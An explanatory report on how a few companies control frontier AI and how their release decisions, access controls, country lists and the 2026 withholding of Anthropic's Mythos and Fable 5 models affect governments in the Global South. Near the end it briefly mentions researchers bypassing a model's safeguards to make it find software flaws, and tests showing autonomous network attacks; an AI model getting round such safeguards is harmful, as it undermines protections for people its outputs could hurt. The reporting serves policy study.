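# Control of Frontier AI by a Few Companies and Its Effects on Governance in the Global South

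## Who controls frontier AI, and what does that control consist of?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on frontier models, as do many newer tools that write software, answer customers or sort medical and legal documents. A handful of companies, mostly American, train these models for users almost everywhere, including in countries whose governments had no say in how the models behave or who may have access to them.

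A model's developer is the company that trains it and controls its first release. A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank, ministry or hospital, that uses the model in its own service. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who holds them can run and modify the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers or a cloud company's and let customers use the model only through a service, in which case the model is called closed-weight. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

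The Global South usually means Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and most of Asia outside its richest economies. Some authors say "Global Majority" instead. The category is loose, including both India, with more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, and countries with no meaningful AI computing capacity. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* describes how sharply countries differ in turning access to AI into jobs or better public services, and lists weak electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions among the causes. China is hard to classify because some statistics count it in the South, but Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and their position has little in common with that of a developer in Kenya or Peru.

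### The companies at the frontier

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI were the five developers with the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capability and the hardware behind it. Epoch AI began with US companies because it knows that industry best, so the list is a guide to size and leaves out Chinese developers that compete on capability with less hardware. The main Chinese developers it leaves out are Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and DeepSeek.

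*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a composite index to compare models over time. On 3 December 2026, the leading publicly available closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Raschka measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a closed model first reached the same score. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

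Other measures put open-weight models further behind. On Epoch AI's own index, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. In its data from that spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 just under 152. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average at around three months in October 2025, so the gap did not shrink over that period. For cyber skills, which matter most to the argument about danger, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI safety institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found the largest lag, eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, compared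 with four to six months on tests with public ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, on purpose or not, towards questions they can see.

A fair estimate of the gap is therefore three to ten months, but this understates the distance to the developers' own best systems because all these comparisons use released models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

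Developers decide whether to make a model open with each release, and their nationality does not settle the choice. China's Alibaba has published many Qwen models but, according to Epoch AI's data, offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. The American companies OpenAI and Google have each released open-weight models alongside their stronger closed ones.

### Five things a developer controls

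Suppose a ministry of health builds a symptom-checking service on a frontier model. The ministry is the deployer, and how much it can see and change varies across the parts of the system.

A health ministry that uses a closed model never holds its weights. It cannot inspect them, keep a copy in case the developer withdraws the model, or retrain them on its patients' language except in whatever limited way the developer sells. With an open-weight model, the ministry can do all of this, and the developer cannot take the copy back. But it still would not know what data the model was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The ministry could run and alter such a model but could not rebuild it or check whether its training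 data included, say, any medical text in Hausa.

Most users reach a closed model through an online service. A ministry's software, for example, sends each request over the internet to computers owned by the developer or sometimes by a cloud company, and gets an answer back. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and share the revenue, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. When a cloud company hosts the model, the ministry depends on that company as well as the developer. The ministry sees the answers, the price and the name of the model. The developer can log the requests, change the version, raise the price, slow the service or end it. Researchers call this arrangement structured access when a developer uses it to limit and monitor what people do. It also allows developers to release a model in stages. Even outside testers often measure the service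 rather than the model alone. Mozilla notes that the index it used scored two leading closed systems, Fable 5 and Sol, "as deployed systems with fallbacks".

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. From outside, the ministry can see that a model refused a request, but not whether the refusal came from the model's training or a separate filter, or where the developer set the threshold. It can add its own filters, but it cannot loosen the developer's when they block a legitimate question, such as one about the dose of a dangerous drug. With an open-weight model, the ministry can adjust the safeguards to local needs. But anyone else can change them too, and Semafor describes the removal of guardrails as the downside of the freedom to modify.

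Test results and incident records are the hardest of the five for outsiders to obtain. Anyone who pays for the service can run public benchmarks on it, which makes comparisons like Raschka's possible. But developers also test for dangerous abilities before release, often on versions that no customer will see, and keep records of misuse and failures afterwards. Outsiders learn only what developers publish or agree to share. Developers also rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates their computing power from electricity capacity and spending, and it calls many of the results substantially uncertain. Open weights do little to help, because the downloaded file contains no log of what went wrong when other people used the model.

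Developers' terms of use are mostly public. They set out which uses the developer forbids, where it offers the service and what it may do with the data it receives. Large customers have some room to bargain, at least over price, and Anthropic's accounts mention contractual discounts. A small hospital has to accept the standard terms or go elsewhere. Open-weight models also have terms, set out in a licence. Epoch AI classes Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted and Google's Gemma 4 as restricted in use. A developer can enforce the terms of its service by cutting off a customer, but to enforce a licence it has to go to court against someone who holds a copy of the model.

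In this field, safety infrastructure means the safeguards, tests, monitoring and incident records for a model, together with the specialists who run them. The developer of a closed model has nearly all of this in-house. A government that gets cheap access to the model gets none of this infrastructure with it.

### Why so few companies

The usual economic explanation for why a few companies control frontier AI begins with fixed costs. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so the average cost per user falls as the number of users grows. If training costs $1 billion and a developer has one million users, each user must cover $1,000 of that plus the cost of their own use. With a hundred million users, the training share falls to $10. A newcomer with an equally good model and fewer users must charge more or lose money. The same model can also serve lawyers, programmers and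 doctors, which spreads the training cost over more users.

The fixed cost of training a frontier model has also grown quickly. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of a study by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, cites a now old estimate of $650 million for training Google's first Gemini model, with the cost at the frontier doubling every six months. *Neural Network Effects*, an October 2024 article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, reports that developers had increased the computing power behind frontier models 4.1-fold a year for fifteen years. At that rate, it grows about 280-fold in four years, so a company that could afford to enter in one year may have far too little money to do so a few years later.

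The claim that *c* is small needs more care than it did in 2024. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. The figure does not separate training from serving customers, but a business that spends nearly half its revenue on computing differs greatly from ordinary software, where an extra copy costs almost nothing. Scale probably protects the leaders at least as much by helping them obtain chips as through a small *c*.

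Chips are scarce, and companies reserve them years ahead. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, as amended on 2 November 2026, disclosed about $895.4 billion in committed spending, most of it for compute and infrastructure. A further amendment on 10 November put the total at $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion is due within twelve months of the end of September and about half before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nolan also reports that compute bought at short notice cost Anthropic much more than compute under its long contracts. A company without the credit to sign a long contract always pays that higher price, if it can find chips to rent.

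The need for skilled staff and data adds to the barrier. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and the leading companies bid against each other for them. Early developers collected text from the open web before many sites blocked them; the summary of Korinek and Vipra's study cites an estimate that 79% of major US news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawler. INET's article adds other effects that would strengthen an existing lead: users supply data that improves the model, customers dislike switching, and a developer can use its best model to help build the next. The article presents these effects as risks that could lead to concentration, and how strong each has proved is an open question.

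Ties to cloud companies are the last part of the explanation, and they make it less clear that developers are in control. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and all three are also its investors, customers and competitors, according to Forlini's account of the prospectus. Anthropic warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". The British think tank Common Wealth had described the pattern two years earlier in *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* (2024). Microsoft paid for part of its stake in OpenAI with credits for its own cloud, and it had ChatGPT's technology months before the public did. Common Wealth's conclusion that OpenAI was a Microsoft "satellite" looks too strong now that OpenAI also rents from Oracle and others, but the mechanism it identified is real.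 Amazon had the largest share of the world cloud market in the first quarter of 2026, followed by Microsoft with 21% and Google with 14%, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q1 2026* (2026).

### How much competition there is

High barriers to entry have not produced a monopoly. INET's article counted fourteen companies that had models better than the original GPT-4 by October 2024. By then, OpenAI had cut the price of its output by 92% in about a year and a half. The article compared the market to the textbook case in which rivals undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of one more sale.

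Anthropic's more recent results also suggest that it lacks a captive market. The company said price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Nolan links this to competitors' lower prices. It made an operating loss that quarter on revenue of $17 billion. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's commitments run for up to two decades, while its customers can leave at any time. Open-weight models now add to the competition. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding and agent work on which Anthropic built its revenue, but that the celebrated DeepSeek-R1 of January 2025 could not. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open model scored three index points below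 the leading closed model, at 60% of the price.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI accounting for 10 to 15%. It expects their combined share to rise.

This competition helps the ministry of health a good deal. It lowers prices and lets the ministry switch if one supplier pulls out, although the ministry would have to test its service again. Competition helps much less with the safeguards and the records. If the ministry switches, a different company holds the incident reports, and the ministry still has no copy. The ministry's options are also limited because the serious rivals are in two countries, and the most capable model at any moment may have no substitute for several months.

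### Where the chips are and where the users are

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone had about a quarter (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026), and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. The remaining share, a little under a quarter, includes other American firms such as SpaceXAI, as well as Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so companies and governments in Africa, Latin America and South and Southeast Asia must own only a small share. The estimates do not cover every owner, but only a very large number of missing chips would change this conclusion.

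A data centre in São Paulo may belong to a company in Seattle, so counting hardware by location does not show who owns it. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census, by location, of the AI chips available for rent in public clouds. The census sorts countries into a "Compute North" with enough hardware to develop AI, a "Compute South" with hardware suited mainly to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. The paper warns that keeping data or chips inside the border can make a country's control look greater than it is when the owner and the supply chain are elsewhere.

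Investment in AI is concentrated where the hardware already is. The five American companies planned to spend between $660 billion and $690 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* (2026). Corporate investment in AI worldwide reached $581.7 billion in 2025, more than double the year before, and Yadav (2026), in *Global AI*, notes that most of it went to economies that already dominated research and hardware. By contrast, *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable national model for $8 million to $14 million on Nvidia's H100 chips. Anthropic has to pay its suppliers about five thousand times the upper figure over twelve months. The study does not claim that such a model would compete at the frontier, and argues that it does not need to.

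Use of AI is spread far more widely than control of it. In the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South used generative AI, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026 the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap widened from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points, though the rate in the North remained about 1.8 times the rate in the South.

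Those rates don't show how many users live in each region. Microsoft's world average for the second quarter, 18.8%, fits the two regional rates only if about four-fifths of the world's working-age people live in what the company counts as the South. The average of 16.3% for late 2025, given in Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), implies the same share. Roughly two-thirds of all users would then live in the South. Microsoft's South must include China to hold four-fifths of working-age people. Many Chinese users are on Chinese models, so the South's share of American developers' users is certainly different from two-thirds and probably lower.

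The best figures for individual countries come from the developers. OpenAI (2026) counted more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India in February 2026, making India its second-largest market after the United States (TechRepublic, *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*, 2026). Brazil is among the top three markets. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that its Brazilian users had nearly doubled in a year and send about 215 million messages a day, and that only one country has more developers building on its models. Yadav lists Indonesia and Nigeria with India and Brazil among the largest and fastest-growing groups of users, and thinks these users give governments bargaining power that they have barely begun to use.

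Governments would have to bargain with little information of their own. OpenAI could report that 35% of the messages it classified from individual accounts in Brazil in June 2026 concerned work, compared with 30% worldwide, because those messages pass through its service. The Brazilian government would need to run a large survey to get even a rough estimate of that share.

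## How do developers decide who gets a model, and when?

A release decision is a developer's choice of whether to make a model available, when, to whom and with what limits. Few laws govern this choice. Each of the largest developers follows its own safety framework, a policy it wrote that lists the dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. After testing, the developer normally publishes a system card, which reports the results for one model.

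### From finished training to public access

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, one test result changed who could use it. OpenAI then followed the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which covered three dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up the development of AI. A model counted as "High" in one of these areas if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and as "Critical" if it could open a new one.

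OpenAI's staff first measure what the model can do in each area and write a report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, compares the results with the thresholds. If the model is rated High in any area, the panel also reviews a second report on the safeguards, and under the framework OpenAI should not release the model until they are strong enough. A model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development. The panel makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

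Outsiders can take part in testing if OpenAI invites them. The company committed to using independent testers when it thought a model needed deeper testing and such testing was feasible, and it has given the American and British governments' AI institutes early access to some models. These testers can report problems they find, but they don't help decide whether to release the model. A health ministry in Kenya or Peru that will later depend on the model has no part in any of these steps.

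OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached its High threshold for cyber capability, but could not rule it out, and so treated a model as High for cyber for the first time. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use the model in OpenAI's own coding tools from the first day. Companies that wanted to build it into their products had to wait for access through the API, which lets other software send requests to the model. OpenAI also diverted requests that looked risky to an older model, and let security professionals apply for fewer restrictions if they proved their identity. A programmer in Nairobi with a subscription could therefore use the model before a start-up there could sell a product that ran on it.

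The framework also allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI said so publicly and judged that the change did not add much to the overall risk. Competition can therefore affect release decisions through the safety policy itself, as well as through commercial pressure.

The US government joined the process with a later model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer. The request probably followed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models, with an emphasis on cybersecurity. This account comes from an internal meeting rather than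 a published rule, so it is limited evidence of how the approvals worked. It does show that a developer's own government can take part in deciding who gets a model.

### Which dangers count

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The frameworks focus on a few catastrophic risks: chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control or automate AI research. The report also lists effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions, but frameworks rarely require a model to pass a test for these effects before release.

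Even on the dangers they cover, the frameworks are weak by the standards of other risky industries. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, and companies may do more or less than that. The frameworks often did not state in numbers how much risk the company would accept, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a release broke the policy.

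OpenAI's April 2025 framework had no step for assessing effects by country or region, and the frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to require one. This is partly because developers define thresholds by what a model could help a person do, such as make a known pathogen, and that hardly depends on where the person lives. The thresholds do not account for whether a country has the laboratories, hospitals or cyber defences to cope.

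OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Kenya's economy produces less than $200 billion a year, so an AI-assisted attack that shut down its mobile payments for a month could be a national disaster and still fall far below the financial threshold. OpenAI also limited its main categories to harms that arrive suddenly or that nobody can undo. This excludes slow damage, such as that from a medical chatbot that gives somewhat worse advice in Hausa than in English for several years. OpenAI has other policies and tests for everyday harms, but these do not carry the same formal power to stop a release.

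A defender of the frameworks could fairly object to a country-by-country study of every model, because the frameworks exist for catastrophes and the study would take longer than the model stays current. The objection is weaker against a short list of questions about the largest markets, since OpenAI already knows that India and Brazil are among them.

### Degrees of access

Developers began to gain more options between publishing a model and keeping it secret around 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied possible misuse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options that appeared between 2018 and 2022 into six levels. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

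| Level | What outsiders can do | Early example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See only what the developer chooses to show | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Get more of the system over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's website or app | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes adjust the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and change the model on their own computers, without all the training material | Meta's OPT-175B |
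| Fully open | Get everything, including the training data | BLOOM, GPT-J |

Staged release differs from the other levels in the table because it describes timing, and a developer can use it to reach any level listed below it. A developer can also restrict the hosted, API and downloadable levels to approved users, which Solaiman calls gating. Gating works poorly for downloads because one approved user can pass the file on. Stability AI planned to offer its image model Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after twelve days.

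Solaiman saw a trade-off along the whole gradient. More openness lets more people audit a system but makes misuse harder to control, while more closure concentrates power. Solaiman warns that this concentration can let large Western developers impose one set of cultural values on users everywhere else. Solaiman also found that large companies had moved towards closure since GPT-2, especially with their most powerful models. The Chinese open-weight models of the past two years depart from that trend, but it still holds for frontier American models.

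*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) provides a theory for the middle of the gradient. Shevlane argues that a model is both information that people can copy, inspect and share, and a tool that they can use to write an essay or sort photographs. In this view, a developer gains little by publishing only part of the information, because users then know either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers, for example, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published it without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Users couldn't run it until they found a substitute for that code online, and after that they could use it without restriction.

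Under structured access, people can use a model without receiving its file. The developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may do what, either through the model's training or through procedures such as vetting customers. Modification controls stop users from removing those limits or rebuilding the model without them. In Shevlane's example of a use control, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, which would damage the model for everyone, or turn away customers who want to use it for diagnosis.

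Anthropic's *Usage Policy* shows how detailed such procedures have become. The version in force since 12 November 2026 allows medical uses, but if a customer uses Claude to interpret a patient's symptoms and advise them, a qualified person must review the advice before the patient receives it. The patient must also be told that AI was involved. Under these terms, the health ministry from the previous section could not run its symptom checker on Claude and send the answers straight to patients' phones. In a district with one nurse for several villages, the review requirement could determine whether the service is possible. There are good medical reasons for the requirement, and the ministry might have chosen it too, but Anthropic ‌made that choice for every country at once.

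Customers can get different terms under the policy in two ways. Anthropic may agree to adjust the restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. It also runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences that give approved applicants looser real-time filters. The life sciences programme could help a public laboratory if the filters keep blocking its legitimate questions about pathogens. Both routes depend on Anthropic's consent and its eligibility rules. Anthropic also monitors use and can suspend a customer it suspects of breaking the policy.

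### Does structured access centralise power?

Shevlane acknowledges the "obvious criticism" that developers might make bad decisions about who should have which abilities, particularly when they earn money from selling them. Nobody may be able to hold developers to account for those decisions.

Shevlane argues that developers need not make the final decision about who gets access to a model. Governments could set rules on which AI abilities developers may offer to whom, just as they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. They could also require developers to let outside researchers examine a model. Independent civil society bodies could set the standards instead. Shevlane also imagines a shared repository, where a central body hosts models from many developers and decides who can use each one.

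The chapter responds that if the developer published everything, each user would be free to use the model as they like but would gain no say over how others use it. Shevlane takes this distinction between a freedom and a power from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, and concludes that only common rules can share out the power that developers hold. Open release may not even help the weak. If handcuffs became widely available, the police would gain most, because the law lets them use handcuffs. Similarly, an employer can put workers under AI surveillance, but a worker can hardly do the same to the employer.

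This is a good argument against treating open weights as democracy, but it understates the value of the freedom they give to someone who has little else. A Nigerian university that holds the weights can retrain a model on Hausa medical text without asking anyone. That may be worth more to the university than a vote on how the world uses AI.

Governments have only partly put Shevlane's answer into practice. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a California law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious safety incidents. These laws cover testing and disclosure but mostly leave developers free to choose their customers. The GPT-5.6 approvals went further, since officials reportedly ruled on individual customers, but they did so at one government's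 request. Anthropic voluntarily runs an External Researcher Access Program. No shared repository of the kind Shevlane imagined controls access to today's frontier models.

A further difficulty for the Global South is that the alcohol comparison depends on the shopkeeper, the customer and the legislature being in the same country, where the customer's family can vote. When the customer is in Accra and the developer is in San Francisco, rules made in Washington or Brussels may limit the developer's power without giving the customer any. A Ghanaian law could bind a developer that wants to do business in Ghana, but it could not make the developer offer its newest model there.

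### Which countries are on the list

The bluntest form of structured access is a list of countries. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish the places they serve and exclude all others. OpenAI warns that it may block the accounts of customers who use its API in unlisted places or offer access to people there. In June 2026, its list covered most of the Global South but left out China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela, as well as Russia and Belarus.

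Anthropic leaves out more countries. Sputnik's *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), an article from Russian state media, reports that Anthropic's November 2026 list omits all of those countries, as well as Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen. Sputnik has an obvious interest in the story, but its account matches an earlier copy of the list on every country it names.

That earlier list, in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*, dates from April 2026 and also omitted ten other countries: the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan and Sudan. Ethiopia alone has more than 100 million people. Addis Insight's *Claude AI Expands Access to Ethiopia* (2026) reported on 1 May that the country had gained access. Until then, some Ethiopian developers had reached Claude through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Anthropic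 issued a new list on 12 May, so others of the ten may also have gained access.

American law probably explains some of the exclusions. The United States has long restricted trade with Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and an American company would risk heavy penalties for ignoring those restrictions. But law cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI is subject to the same rules and its June list included Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen, and all ten countries that Anthropic left out in April. The other exclusions must reflect each company's judgement of risk, cost or demand, though OpenAI gives no reasons in its list.

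Anthropic gives general reasons for restricting access. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, its September 2025 statement, cites legal, regulatory and security risks, then discusses China at length. Anthropic says Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever those companies operate. It adds that they could train their own models on Claude's answers and compete with American and allied companies. The security argument is serious, but the argument about competition is partly commercial, and Shevlane's critics worry about this mixture of motives. None of these reasons explains why people in Yemen cannot use Claude.

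The same statement extended the ban to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. This rule applies even in supported countries. A Nigerian payments company with a Chinese majority shareholder cannot use Claude, even though a Nigerian-owned competitor can.

Several outlets wrongly reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had just imposed a new ban. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced rules that took effect on 12 November, and the company described most of the changes as clarifications. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the country lists of May and November and found them identical. The rules exclude people who are physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there, and companies controlled by owners there. They also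 exclude the employees of companies registered there, even those who work elsewhere. For example, an engineer in Bogotá who works for a Venezuelan firm is not allowed to use Claude, although Colombia is a supported country.

Anthropic needs to know where users are to enforce its location rules. In November 2025, it required a phone number from a supported location to log in. It now also asks some users for identity documents, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that using Claude from an unsupported region can trigger such a check. The published rules concern location and company ties, not citizenship. Yet Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes Russian passport holders, one of them a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who said they lost their accounts after a check. Anthropic has not confirmed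 that nationality was the cause. Some users with Chinese passports also said they lost access, while others kept it. These reports are too few and too inconsistent to show that nationality affects access, but if it does, the many Venezuelans, Syrians and Afghans who live abroad have reason to worry.

Anthropic also restricts access through intermediaries. Its customers may not give anyone access in breach of the regional rules, and nobody may resell Claude or pass requests through to it without authorisation. A start-up in Nairobi that builds a tutoring app on Claude therefore has to help enforce those rules at its own expense by keeping out pupils in unsupported countries.

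OpenAI has taken a different approach by requiring intermediaries to get its approval. The rule, announced on 21 October 2026, applies from 20 November to services that connect users directly to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). It covers model routers and gateways, which let a customer reach many companies' models through one account. Approved services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. OpenAI has a plausible safety reason, since a router can hide who is sending a dangerous request. But a small regional router will find the rule harder to meet than a large one, because it has fewer staff to run investigations. If it fails the review, its customers will have to deal with OpenAI directly or find a larger intermediary, which is probably foreign.

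## What happened when the most capable models were withheld in 2026?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it would make available only to organisations it chose. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, including previously unknown ones, and at working out how to exploit them. Over the next eight months, other governments found out how much their access to such models depended on Anthropic and the US government.

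### Project Glasswing

The chosen organisations got Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme in which they use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers exploit them. About 50 had access at the start. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) lists eleven partners besides Anthropic: the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security software companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; Apple; the network equipment maker Cisco; the bank JPMorgan Chase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. All eleven have their headquarters in the United States.

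FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* reports that independent tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks without human direction, doing work that would take professionals days. Some security experts thought the model was the expected next step in AI's progress and saw less reason for alarm. The British government could use its own tests to judge the danger, while governments without access had to rely on what Anthropic and the institute chose to publish.

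On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, as it set out in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new group included companies in power, water, health care, communications and hardware, and many of them maintain code that other organisations rely on. Anthropic looked for partners where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and it estimated that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

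Anthropic did not name the countries. It said that most of the new partners provide critical infrastructure to many others, and that it intended to extend its geographical reach much further. The announcement does not show whether the group included a bank in Nigeria, a power company in Peru or a hospital network in Indonesia. Discretion is reasonable, because a full list of partners would identify tempting targets for attackers, but without one outsiders cannot check how widely access has spread.

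### The June export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public could buy Fable 5, which had filters that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests along with many harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government that barred all foreign nationals from both models, effective immediately. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced that day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, to make sure it complied. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable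 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software or know-how abroad. Under American law, letting a foreigner use a technology inside the United States can also count as exporting it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

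The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order withheld an ability that foreigners could easily get elsewhere, in one case from a supplier outside American jurisdiction. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the directive gave no details of the government's concern, so most of the public account comes from Anthropic.

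If the health ministry from the earlier sections had moved its symptom checker to Fable 5 on its release day, it would have lost the model without warning three days later and waited 19 days to get it back. It could have returned to an older model, such as Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's other models kept working. But some software switches to the newest model automatically, and Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their tools had done so. Few public services could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, so the damage in the Global South was probably small. A similar order against a model that had been in use for a year would do far more harm, and the ministry's government would have no more say in that order than it had in this one.

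Access returned in stages, starting with US organisations. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic by letter to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), all of them US organisations, according to Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

| Dates in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
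| From 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| From 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more in over 15 countries, once they met the security requirements |
| 9 to 12 June | Fable 5 | Anthropic's customers in general |
| 9 to 12 June | Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | Mythos 5 | A set of US organisations |
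| From 1 July | Fable 5 | Customers in all the countries Anthropic serves |

The order's effect on Mythos Preview, the model that the Glasswing partners had used since April, is less certain. Anthropic said on 12 June that the order would not affect its other models. Read literally, that includes Mythos Preview, so foreign partners may have kept access to it throughout, but Anthropic did not name the model.

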